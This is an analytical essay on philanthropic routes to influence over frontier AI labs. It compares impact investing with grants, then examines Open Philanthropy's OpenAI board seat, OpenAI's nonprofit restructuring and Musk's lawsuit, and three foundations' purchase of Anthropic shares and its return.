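*What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* (Cole, Jeng and colleagues, 2023) compared the portfolios of impact and traditional investors. The impact investors were more patient, took more risk and put more money into disadvantaged areas and new industries. But the study found only "limited support" for the claim that they finance companies that other investors would not.

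Rittenberg, writing for SSTI, a US group concerned with technology-based economic development, explains how the researchers reached that result. Of the funding rounds that involved impact investors, 60% also included at least one traditional investor, and the researchers assumed that another traditional investor could have taken the impact investor's place. Only about 7% of impact investors never invested alongside traditional ones. After adding some who occasionally did but otherwise behaved differently, the researchers estimated that about 12% of impact investors were making investments that traditional investors would not have covered.

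Rittenberg thinks this is too harsh, and is partly right, since a traditional investor may have joined a round because the impact investor went first. The researchers tested for this by checking whether traditional investors changed where they invested after an impact investor they had worked with raised a new fund. They found no significant change, but they checked only whether the traditional investors put money into poorer and less densely populated areas, not whether they backed newer industries or waited longer for a return. Rittenberg also questions the sample, which was narrowed from 2,747 investors to 277 funds. SSTI has its own interest here, since some of its members are impact investors. The true share is probably above 12%, but nothing in the study suggests that most impact money is extra.

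The evidence on how much return impact investors give up is firmer. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) studied 4,659 venture capital and growth funds between 1995 and 2014, and classed 159 as impact funds because they stated both a social and a financial aim. The impact funds returned 4.7 percentage points a year less than the others, after adjusting for industry, location, starting year and the manager's experience.

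The low returns could have been unexpected, so the researchers also tested whether investors had knowingly accepted them. For each year, they looked at which of the available funds each investor chose and estimated the return the investor could have expected from each fund, given what was known at the time. They then measured how much a higher expected return and an impact label each raised the chance of investing. By this comparison, investors were willing to give up between 2.5 and 3.7 percentage points of return a year for impact.

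Development organisations and foundations, which have a social mission, gave up more in returns, at 3.4 to 6.2 points. Foundations alone showed only a small willingness to accept lower returns, and only in some versions of the analysis. Investors under laws that restrict investing for non-financial reasons gave up less. The data end in 2014, a year before the IRS told foundations they could accept lower returns to serve their mission, so foundations may have become more willing since.

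These findings don't necessarily contradict the Kapor Capital investors who call the lost return a myth. Barber and colleagues note that socially responsible mutual funds, which buy shares on stock exchanges, have performed about as well as other mutual funds. So the review that Kapor cites could find no loss overall even if there is one for young private companies. Kapor's own fund may also be one of the exceptions.

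To calculate c from the annual figures, suppose comparable funds return 10% a year and the money stays invested for ten years. Giving up 2.5 points a year then costs about 21% of the investment's value, and giving up 4.7 points costs about 35%. With e = 1.2 and g = 1 as before, the investment beats a grant only if at least 17% of the capital is extra in the first case and 29% in the second. If 12% is extra, the ratios are about 0.7 and 0.4, so the grant does better in both cases.

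This calculation is rough because the 12% is a share of investors, not dollars, and none of these studies is about AI safety. But it suggests that an average impact investment is unlikely to outperform even an ordinary grant, and that a foundation should have a specific reason to think its deal is better than average.

NextBillion's *Impact Investing 2.0* (2013) counted more than 18 leading practitioners who responded to the sceptics Brest and Born, and rejected the impression that the field lacked a coherent body of good practice. Choi argued that an ordinary investor who moves money from harmful companies to useful ones must do some good, even if less than an investor who puts impact first. That may be true across millions of investors, but it is less help to a foundation with a limited budget, which needs to know whether investing would do more good than a grant.

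Other practitioners accept the cost and defend it. Miller Center's *True Cost of Impact First Investing* (2026) covers eight organisations that make small, hands-on investments in early-stage social enterprises, and calls return concessions "the cost of inclusion". These investors deliberately choose investments where c is high because they expect a to be high too.

### When shares do more than a grant could

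An investment can sometimes achieve what a grant to the same organisation can't. Roth (2020), in *Impact Investing*, models a social enterprise that could take either. An investor can curb wasteful spending because the enterprise has to earn back the money. Investment may also let the enterprise pursue profitable opportunities and grow larger than grants would support.

Roth applies the model to Husk Power Systems, an Indian company that generates electricity from rice husks. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the Shell Foundation made four grants to Husk between 2008 and 2011, which paid for research, pilot projects, training and expansion. Impact investors lent it $1.65 million on easy terms in 2009 and led a $5 million share sale in 2012, by which time Husk was supplying electricity to 200,000 people. The grants and investments overlapped, and both helped the company expand,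 so a funder need not treat them as competing options. But impact investors still led the 2012 share sale, and Brest and Born could only hope that ordinary investors would follow.

Microfinance, which makes small loans to poor people, eventually attracted ordinary investors. Donors first paid to show that the idea worked, and social investors then helped lenders grow. When the Mexican lender Compartamos sold shares to the public in 2007, buyers wanted far more than were on offer. Critics accused it of compromising its social mission. By the usual measure of impact investing, Compartamos was a success because it no longer needed charity. But by then its early backers had the least power over how it treated borrowers.

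Whether socially minded owners change how companies behave seems to depend on the setting. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues found that socially responsible funds pick companies that already pollute less and treat workers better, but found no sign that the funds improve them. Lerner, Lithell and Phillips found that private companies with impact investors gave more of their pay rises to minorities and rank-and-file staff, which suggests that the social aims were genuine. An investor in a small private company can negotiate conditions before handing over the money. A foundation that buys a small stake in a large AI company, alongside investors with billions to spend, has much less bargaining power.

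## OpenAI: donations that became a company

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, the engineer Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. OpenAI told the IRS that it wanted to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. By 2025 it was a company, and the charity held about a quarter of its shares.

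The founders announced $1 billion in funding. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others did not, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published. Donors never gave most of the $1 billion. They gave about $137 million in the first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. OpenAI puts Musk's contribution at less than $45 million, and OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts it at $38 million. Because these were gifts, the donors received no shares.

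### What nonprofit status bought

The donations paid for a laboratory that could compete with Google for researchers without matching its salaries. Brockman offered ten people jobs at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. The mission and the absence of investors probably attracted them, along with the chance to work with one another. The Chronicle credits OpenAI's nonprofit status and its charter, which promised to avoid a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", but the charter can't have attracted the first recruits because OpenAI published it only in 2018. A company might have raised the same money from investors, but it would have had to pay the same people more.

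Being a charity also made OpenAI's stated motives easier to believe, and the founders knew it. In notes from a September 2017 call, published by OpenAI, Musk talks about turning the nonprofit into some kind of corporation and says they must "not lose moral high ground". OpenAI chose these extracts for a legal fight with Musk, but they still show a founder treating the lab's reputation for altruism as an asset less than two years after its launch.

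### The 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made the best-documented attempt to gain influence over OpenAI through a donation. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with another director, oversaw the lab's safety and governance work.

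Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly for the board seat. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from what the money would pay for. It thought "transformative" AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, a few leading labs would have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. A funder close to one of those labs could encourage safety research there, make such work more respectable elsewhere and learn early where the field was going. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for early analysis of policy problems and for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

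The board seat looked more valuable because OpenAI was a nonprofit. At a company, shareholders can usually replace a director who puts safety ahead of profit. OpenAI had no shareholders, so a majority of its board could in principle stop anything OpenAI did.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Few funders disclose this much, but the disclosure didn't remove the conflict. Open Philanthropy said it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs based largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before Open Philanthropy published it.

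The grant drew immediate criticism. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting a respected safety funder's endorsement. On this view, Open Philanthropy was using its reputation as well as its money to get the board seat.

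Evidence from Musk's later lawsuit suggests that the cash mattered more than Hoffman assumed. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. In 2018 OpenAI raised just under $50 million of the $100 million it sought, according to *The Verge*'s trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring". Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, was a major donor, and if it paid its $10 million for 2018 on schedule, it supplied about a fifth of that year's total.

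The grant probably made some difference to OpenAI. Without it, OpenAI would more likely have gone to investors sooner or relied more on its other donors than closed. This doesn't show that the extra money did good, because most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, and a general support grant paid for that work as well as for safety.

### The capped-profit company and the 2023 crisis

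By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power. They and Musk agreed that this meant creating a for-profit entity but could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted to own a majority of it, control the board initially and be chief executive, and later suggested merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. He left in February 2018.

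In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, at first 100 times, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept full control of the business and the right to decide what to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

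The board had the same formal power as when Karnofsky joined, but it now relied on people it could not command. Microsoft and other investors supplied the money, and employees held stakes whose value depended on the company's growth.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, so Open Philanthropy had no seat when the directors fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, so the funder's ideas may have had some influence on the board even after Karnofsky left.

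The crisis is an imperfect test of whether a grant can buy influence over safety. The directors cited a lack of candour rather than a particular dangerous model, and people still disagree about how much safety concerns contributed. Outsiders also cannot tell what Karnofsky achieved in the quieter years before, because board discussions are confidential. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did, but the public has little basis for answering that question.

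But the crisis exposed a weakness in the theory. A director's vote matters only as far as the board can carry out its decisions, and this board could not withstand losing the staff and the investors together. Philanthropists had given the lab $10 million a year, but it would soon need billions.

After the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, investors told him they never again wanted a nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk, Fortune (2025) reported. According to another Fortune article (2025), Microsoft's chief executive sought a more stable board, and Microsoft executive Dee Templeton joined it for some months as a nonvoting member.

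### The plan to separate the nonprofit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that would run independently of the nonprofit. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder, lose its special say over the company's AI, and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI was a Delaware charity with its assets in California, so it needed at least the tacit consent of both states' attorneys general, who supervise charities on the public's behalf. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

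Civil society groups asked the two officials to intervene. Omidyar Network helped petition California's attorney general. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal advocates and others published an open letter under the name Not For Private Gain, and a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI also campaigned. The limits on foundations' lobbying did not stop them from funding this work, because the groups were asking officials to enforce existing charity law, not to pass a bill.

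On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The two attorneys general spent months on the details, and in late October they agreed not to object to a revised version. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the abandoned plan and the outcome:

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
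|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full | A minority shareholder's vote | Approval of safety and security decisions; power to appoint and remove the company's directors |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | In safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers |
| Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the company's legal charter |
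| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold within 15 years |

The nonprofit's strongest power is that its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee had this power before the restructuring and keeps it under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, and must pay for any experts the state hires to review the change.

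The effect of these powers depends on who uses them. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to raise the number of nonprofit directors who were not on the company's board from one to two. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

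OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to impose its judgement on the business in 2023 and failed, even though it had more formal power then than it has now. That failure is a better reason to doubt the new structure than the one Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He said the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business, which overlooks the 2023 attempt.

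It is hard to say whether 26% was a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose the old caps allowed investors to take a total of C, and that the company eventually paid out a total of V. Ignoring the nonprofit's small ordinary stake, the old terms gave it V − C whenever V was larger than C. The new terms give it 0.26V. The old terms are therefore better when:

V − C > 0.26V, or V > 1.35C

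The nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became enormously successful, in exchange for a solid share of a more ordinary success. OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders can't calculate C. It also hasn't said how many extra shares the nonprofit would receive after a tenfold rise, which would take growth of about 17% a year for 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this bonus gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when it should be judging whether a model is safe.

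### How much credit the advocates deserve

Several groups were pushing OpenAI in the same direction, but the inquiries by the attorneys general of Delaware and California began before the open letter and were not prompted by it. Delaware's attorney general opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news reports of the planned conversion and six months before the letter. In October 2025 California's attorney general told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half.

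Musk also changed OpenAI's incentives. In February 2025 he led an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which made it harder to defend the stake of about $30 billion then under discussion for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's statement cites a *Financial Times* report from the same month that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover. So OpenAI may have had its own reasons for letting the nonprofit choose the company's directors.

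The participants explain OpenAI's change of plan slightly differently. Delaware's Department of Justice says it came after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general, while OpenAI said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both offices. Each had some reason to prefer its version, since officials like to show results and a company would rather appear to have listened than to have given way. Ten days later, in a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) accused powerful detractors, including Musk, of sponsoring a "false narrative" for commercial gain.

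The attorneys general deserve most of the credit, because only they could credibly threaten to block the deal. Delaware also hired an investment bank to examine the finances, so the larger stake probably came more from that work and Musk's bid than from the campaign. The advocates most plausibly influenced the safety terms. Some of them had worked at OpenAI and knew its early promises. The advocates wrote again on 12 May, after the reversal, to list what was still wrong, and they judged that the final terms addressed many of those concerns, "though far from all". A lawyer in the Delaware office later called the charter a key concession. But officials whose job is to protect a charity's purpose could have asked for much of this unprompted, so the match between the letters and the terms does not prove that the letters caused them.

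### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, as a donor, sued OpenAI in 2024 to enforce its original purpose, arguing that its leaders had broken the charitable trust under which he gave. He testified that he donated more than $10 million after assurances that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and that he decided only in late 2022 that it was breaking the deal, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he gave the money without conditions (The Decoder, 2026).

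On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested that this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026).

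The rest of the case continues. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal before the remaining claims were resolved. By 10 August the court had not granted one and he had not appealed. Most of the remaining claims are that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, and the judge has expressed doubts about them because competition in AI is fierce. OpenAI also has counterclaims. In July the judge appointed a mediator for the whole dispute.

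Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. That antitrust case does not concern his donations. It is due for trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

The result is discouraging for donors who rely on a shared understanding of what their money is for. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and could afford any lawyer, but he still got no ruling on whether it had kept its word. A funder that cares about a lab's legal form would do better to write the condition into the grant and to act quickly if the lab breaks it.

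### The cost of each route

Open Philanthropy's $30 million gave it a board seat for a few years, while OpenAI was still choosing its structure and research. The grant also brought contacts and knowledge, which were part of what Open Philanthropy wanted. In exchange, it lent its name to OpenAI and took on a conflict of interest. Its influence had no legal protection once the seat was gone, and its past donation gave it no vote when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

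The total cost of the later campaign is not public. A rough calculation suggests that the advocates needed only a small share of the credit to justify a large budget. At a $500 billion valuation, raising the nonprofit's stake from 9–19% to 26% is worth $35–85 billion. If a campaign that cost $10 million (an invented figure) was responsible for one-thousandth of that, it secured $35–85 million for charity, not counting the value of the safety powers.

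That estimate needs a large discount. Most of the stake is paper wealth, not cash for grants, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out, and its value to the public depends on how well the OpenAI Foundation eventually spends it. Besides requiring money, the campaign brought legal burdens, as OpenAI served subpoenas on several of its nonprofit critics during the dispute with Musk.

The comparison also favours the advocates because it is made in hindsight. In 2017 nobody knew whether OpenAI would matter, so Open Philanthropy's grant was speculative, as it said at the time. By 2025 campaigners had a specific proposal to oppose and two officials with the authority to stop it. Advocacy of this kind is cheap when such an opening exists, but nobody could have funded it in 2017.

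The campaign also depended on OpenAI having begun as a charity, a decision the first donors had helped to fund. Its assets therefore had to serve a public purpose, and the attorneys general could insist on it, a power they would not have had over an ordinary start-up. The charitable form gave the public a claim on OpenAI that lasted much longer than any single donor's influence, and small gifts created that claim just as well as Open Philanthropy's $30 million.

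### What funders now ask nonprofit labs

EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab whose funders ask whether it will "pull an OpenAI", exists because of OpenAI's change of direction. In 2020, soon after creating the capped-profit company, OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 without the source code. Stella Biderman and other researchers on Discord were angry that outsiders could not study the model, so they set out to build an open alternative. The group became a nonprofit in early 2023, with support from Open Philanthropy, Omidyar Network and two AI companies.

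Funders' questions have changed since 2017. That year, Open Philanthropy planned to check whether OpenAI's leaders still shared its values, whether OpenAI was still among the best labs, and whether the partnership was making a difference. Its list of questions did not include whether OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

A mission statement no longer does much to assure funders that a nonprofit won't become a company, since OpenAI had one. EleutherAI offers better evidence because it has stopped trying to build the largest open models. It studies how models reach decisions and maintains training data that other researchers use, on less than $3 million a year, so it doesn't need the kind of capital that led OpenAI to investors.

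The Allen Institute for AI made a similar choice with much more money. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it a year before OpenAI, with a similar mission and comparable funding. It is still a nonprofit, and it has increasingly moved towards work that companies neglect, such as software that detects illegal fishing. These are only two labs, but they suggest that a lab can stay a charity if it gives up competing to build the most powerful models. This is awkward for a foundation that wants influence at the frontier, because the labs most likely to keep their promises have the least say over how the most powerful systems develop.

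Besides asking for assurances, funders could write grant agreements that require a lab to repay the money, or give shares to an independent charity, if it becomes a company. Such a clause would have been a small burden on OpenAI in 2017, and EleutherAI could easily accept one. But it wouldn't solve EleutherAI's more immediate problem, which is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hire away its staff at three or four times the pay.

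## Three foundations that bought shares in Anthropic

In March 2024 the Ford Foundation paid $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million for shares in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Open Philanthropy had gained a seat on OpenAI's board by making a grant, and these three funders tried to gain some influence over a frontier lab by becoming shareholders. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they worried about safety. The three funders bought their shares four months after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman.

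These were small sums for the buyers. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, the fullest account of the deal, puts the Ford Foundation's size at $16 billion, with $1 billion set aside for mission-related investments. The Anthropic shares used 0.5% of that allowance. The article discloses that Ford is an investor in ImpactAlpha and that both Ford and Omidyar have sponsored its projects, so ImpactAlpha isn't a neutral observer. Omidyar makes both grants and investments, and has built a $30 million portfolio in generative AI, according to Associated Press' *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder’s philanthropy* (2026), which does not say how much of it is grants. All three funders bought the Anthropic shares with money from their standard investment pools, which would probably have gone into other investments rather than grants.

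### How FTX's shares came up for sale

Mike Kubzansky, then Omidyar's chief executive, first asked to buy new shares in an Anthropic funding round. He was too late, but Anthropic soon called back about shares owned by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had led Anthropic's second big funding round, when the company had about 40 staff, according to Anthropic's announcement. FTX invested $500 million and still held about 7.8% of Anthropic in early 2024, according to ABI, an institute for bankruptcy professionals. By then Bankman-Fried had been convicted, and the managers of FTX's estate were selling its assets. Some FTX customers objected to the sale of the Anthropic stake, but the estate compromised with them and a Delaware court approved the sale.

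The estate sold two-thirds of the stake, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. More than half went to an investment company that Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links to the government of Abu Dhabi. The trading firm Jane Street spent nearly $100 million, and its head of quantitative research personally spent another $20 million, according to Unchained. The head of research bought nearly three times as much as the three foundations together.

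Together, the foundations bought just under 250,000 shares, of which Omidyar Network (2024) announced buying just under 50,000. At about $30 a share, $1.5 million bought about 50,000. If 29.5 million shares were two-thirds of a 7.8% stake, Anthropic had about 567 million shares, and the foundations owned roughly 0.04% of the company.

The $7.5 million went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic, which had issued the shares years earlier. Another bidder would almost certainly have bought them if the foundations had not, so by the additionality test the purchase gave the company no extra capital. Buying into the earlier round would have added little more, because Anthropic raised $7.3 billion in about a year and had no trouble finding investors. Kubzansky called nearly a dozen foundation heads about the FTX shares, and he recalled some of those who declined asking, "What do they need our money for?"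 Others were interested but could not get approval before the auction closed.

The case for the purchase has to rest on what the foundations could influence, what they could learn and what they could earn.

### What the buyers wanted

Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha that the main request was for workers to have "a seat at the table" when companies adopt AI. He imagined a toolkit of good practice that Anthropic could give its business customers. The foundations also hoped to consult regularly with the company, so they could raise problems as investors and not only as advocates. Omidyar hoped that investors who shared Anthropic's mission, even with a small stake, would help protect its safety work from commercial pressure.

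Ford and Nathan Cummings rarely buy shares in individual companies and usually invest through fund managers, but Rey Ramsey, the president of Nathan Cummings, called Anthropic "the ultimate learning opportunity".

None of these hopes had contractual backing. The foundations had no board seat and no side letter, a private agreement that gives an investor extra rights. Kubzansky said they were "under no illusions" about how much influence they would have.

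Some supporters were more optimistic. In ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech*, Lyel Resner and Wilneida Negrón wondered whether the three might "punch above their weight". Andrea Armeni of New York University told them that these investors could have an outsized voice despite a small stake. But Susan Mac Cormac, a corporate lawyer quoted in the same article, thinks the key is governance terms that give socially minded investors a voice on the board, together with legal protection for the company's purpose. The foundations had not negotiated such terms. Resner and Negrón also argue that investors have the most leverage when a company is young, and by 2024 Amazon had already invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

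### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic already had a body to protect its mission, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints and can remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as five "financially disinterested" people who would choose a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. Trustees must see that the company pursues its mission as well as profit, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

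Anthropic picked the first trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones in consultation with the company, and no trustee may have a financial stake in it (Anthropic (2026)). Shareholders do not vote on who becomes a trustee.

The trust had little power when the foundations bought their shares. In December 2023 it chose one director out of five, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It has since appointed directors including Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings, and the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 lets it elect a majority. It still can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because it can only elect and remove directors, who oversee the company in the usual way, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

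Omidyar welcomed the trust as "a buffer against direct investor influence". But Omidyar is an investor too, so the better the buffer works, the less direct influence even a well-meaning shareholder has over the company.

The listing reduced shareholders' influence further. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company controlled by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Holders of ordinary voting shares, known as Class A, have the other 49.9%. The founders could therefore defeat a proposal to consult workers even if every Class A shareholder voted for it. The foundations have about 0.01% of the vote, assuming they still hold all the shares they bought.

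These rules might well make Anthropic safer. A profit-seeking investor who wants the company to cut its safety work faces the same 50.1%, and the prospectus warns that the company may make decisions that hurt its share price. *Investor Brief*, from the shareholder activism group Open MIC, uses SpaceX as a cautionary example to argue against giving founders extra votes in AI companies, because nobody outside can correct a founder who turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's trust is supposed to provide that correction, but the trustees answer mainly to one another. Anthropic also qualifies as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the stock exchange's rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

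The biggest threats to the mission may arise outside shareholder votes. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* asked in 2024 whether the structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, whose money Anthropic needed. A chapter in the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that governance devices have failed to stop such companies from drifting from their missions and will keep failing, because the main danger is the surrounding technology industry, not traditional shareholders. OpenAI's 2023 crisis supports this view. Staff and a major partner reversed the board's decision without a shareholder vote, so a friendly 0.04% stake would have made no difference.

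People from the foundation world have also gained influence at Anthropic without buying shares. In January 2026 the trust appointed as a trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who chairs the board of the Hewlett Foundation, another large American grantmaker, and co-led California's working group on frontier AI models. He helps choose most of Anthropic's board. The trust chose him for his experience in law and government, and the rules required him to have no financial stake in the company.

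### Signs of influence

Two years after the purchase, ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reported two benefits: a large gain in value and "greater visibility into the industry". It did not mention a worker toolkit or any decision at Anthropic that the foundations had changed. ImpactAlpha is an investment magazine with ties to the buyers, so it would have had every reason to report such a success. Private conversations may have had effects that nobody has made public, but the foundations have given outsiders no way to check.

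Anthropic has made costly decisions for safety since 2024. In spring 2026 it limited the release of its Mythos model after finding that the model could find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws. ImpactAlpha describes the decision as voluntary and does not credit the shareholders. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so the company might have done the same whoever its investors were.

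Learning from the investment is a more plausible benefit, though its value is hard to estimate. Ford and Omidyar staff may understand frontier labs better because they dealt with one as investors. But they could have learned some of this without owning shares, because AI companies regularly meet foundations and advocacy groups, and anyone can now read about Anthropic's finances and control in detail in its prospectus.

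Omidyar's leaders do not seem to think that owning shares can replace public rules. In March 2026, the Trump administration was retaliating against Anthropic for refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its models. That month Michele Jawando, who was about to succeed Kubzansky as chief executive, told the Associated Press that responsible AI "shouldn't be just one company's mantra" and that the real problem was the lack of a public governance framework. Kubzansky left to set up an investor network with its own fund.

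### The return

ImpactAlpha reported in 2026 that the stake had risen "approximately 30-fold". That figure was too high at the time, but the gain had nearly reached it by November.

Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The foundations' 250,000 shares became 2.5 million, and the $30 per share they had paid is comparable to $3 after the split. The table uses Protos' prices, except for the listing price of $83, which comes from NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. The table assumes that the foundations kept all their shares.

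| Date | Price per share after the split | Value of the three stakes | Multiple of the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (purchase) | $3.00 | $7.5m | 1 |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $14m | 1.9 |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $35m | 4.7 |
| February and April 2026 | $25.91 | $65m | 8.6 |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $147m | 20 |
| November 2026 (listing) | $83.00 | $208m | 28 |

The 2026 article also gives the combined purchase as $5 million, but Ford alone spent that much. Dividing the May value of $147 million by $5 million does give about 30, so ImpactAlpha may have used an early estimate of the May price and the wrong purchase total.

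Anthropic's value grew much faster than the value of the foundations' stake. The FTX sale implied a valuation of about $17 billion, and the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, nearly 90 times as much. But Anthropic kept issuing new shares to raise money and pay staff, which diluted the foundations' stake from about 0.04% of the company to less than 0.02%.

At the listing price, Ford's shares were worth about $138 million, Omidyar's about $42 million and Nathan Cummings' about $28 million. That is a substantial sum for Nathan Cummings, which had an endowment of about $450 million in 2018.

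It is unclear whether any of the three has sold its shares. ImpactAlpha wrote in spring 2026 as if they still held them. Investors offered 23.6 million existing shares in the listing, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic did not name the sellers. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Amazon can't sell for six months to a year and that many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027.

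None of the three has announced how it will spend its gain. The 5% payout rule requires a foundation to distribute part of the gain even if it never sells its shares. If Ford's shares stayed at $138 million for a year, they would add about $7 million to the minimum it must distribute, which is more than Ford paid for the shares. But Ford could spend that money on any charitable purpose.

The financial return is the best argument for the purchase. The combined gain of $200 million equals about a third of what the philanthropists in Manifund's list gave to AI safety and governance in 2025. If the foundations spent it on governance work, the purchase could do a lot for AI policy even if it had little influence on Anthropic. But this argument depends on hindsight, because a foundation choosing shares in 2024 could not count on a 28-fold gain. Most foundations that bought into promising technology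 companies in other years gained far less.

### Funding critics while owning shares

A foundation that owns shares in an AI lab gains when the lab does well, so it might go easier on the industry. This was a minor concern at the time of the purchase, because $1.5 million was a trivial sum for Omidyar. It is more serious now that the Anthropic shares have risen in value and are worth more than Omidyar's whole $30 million generative AI portfolio.

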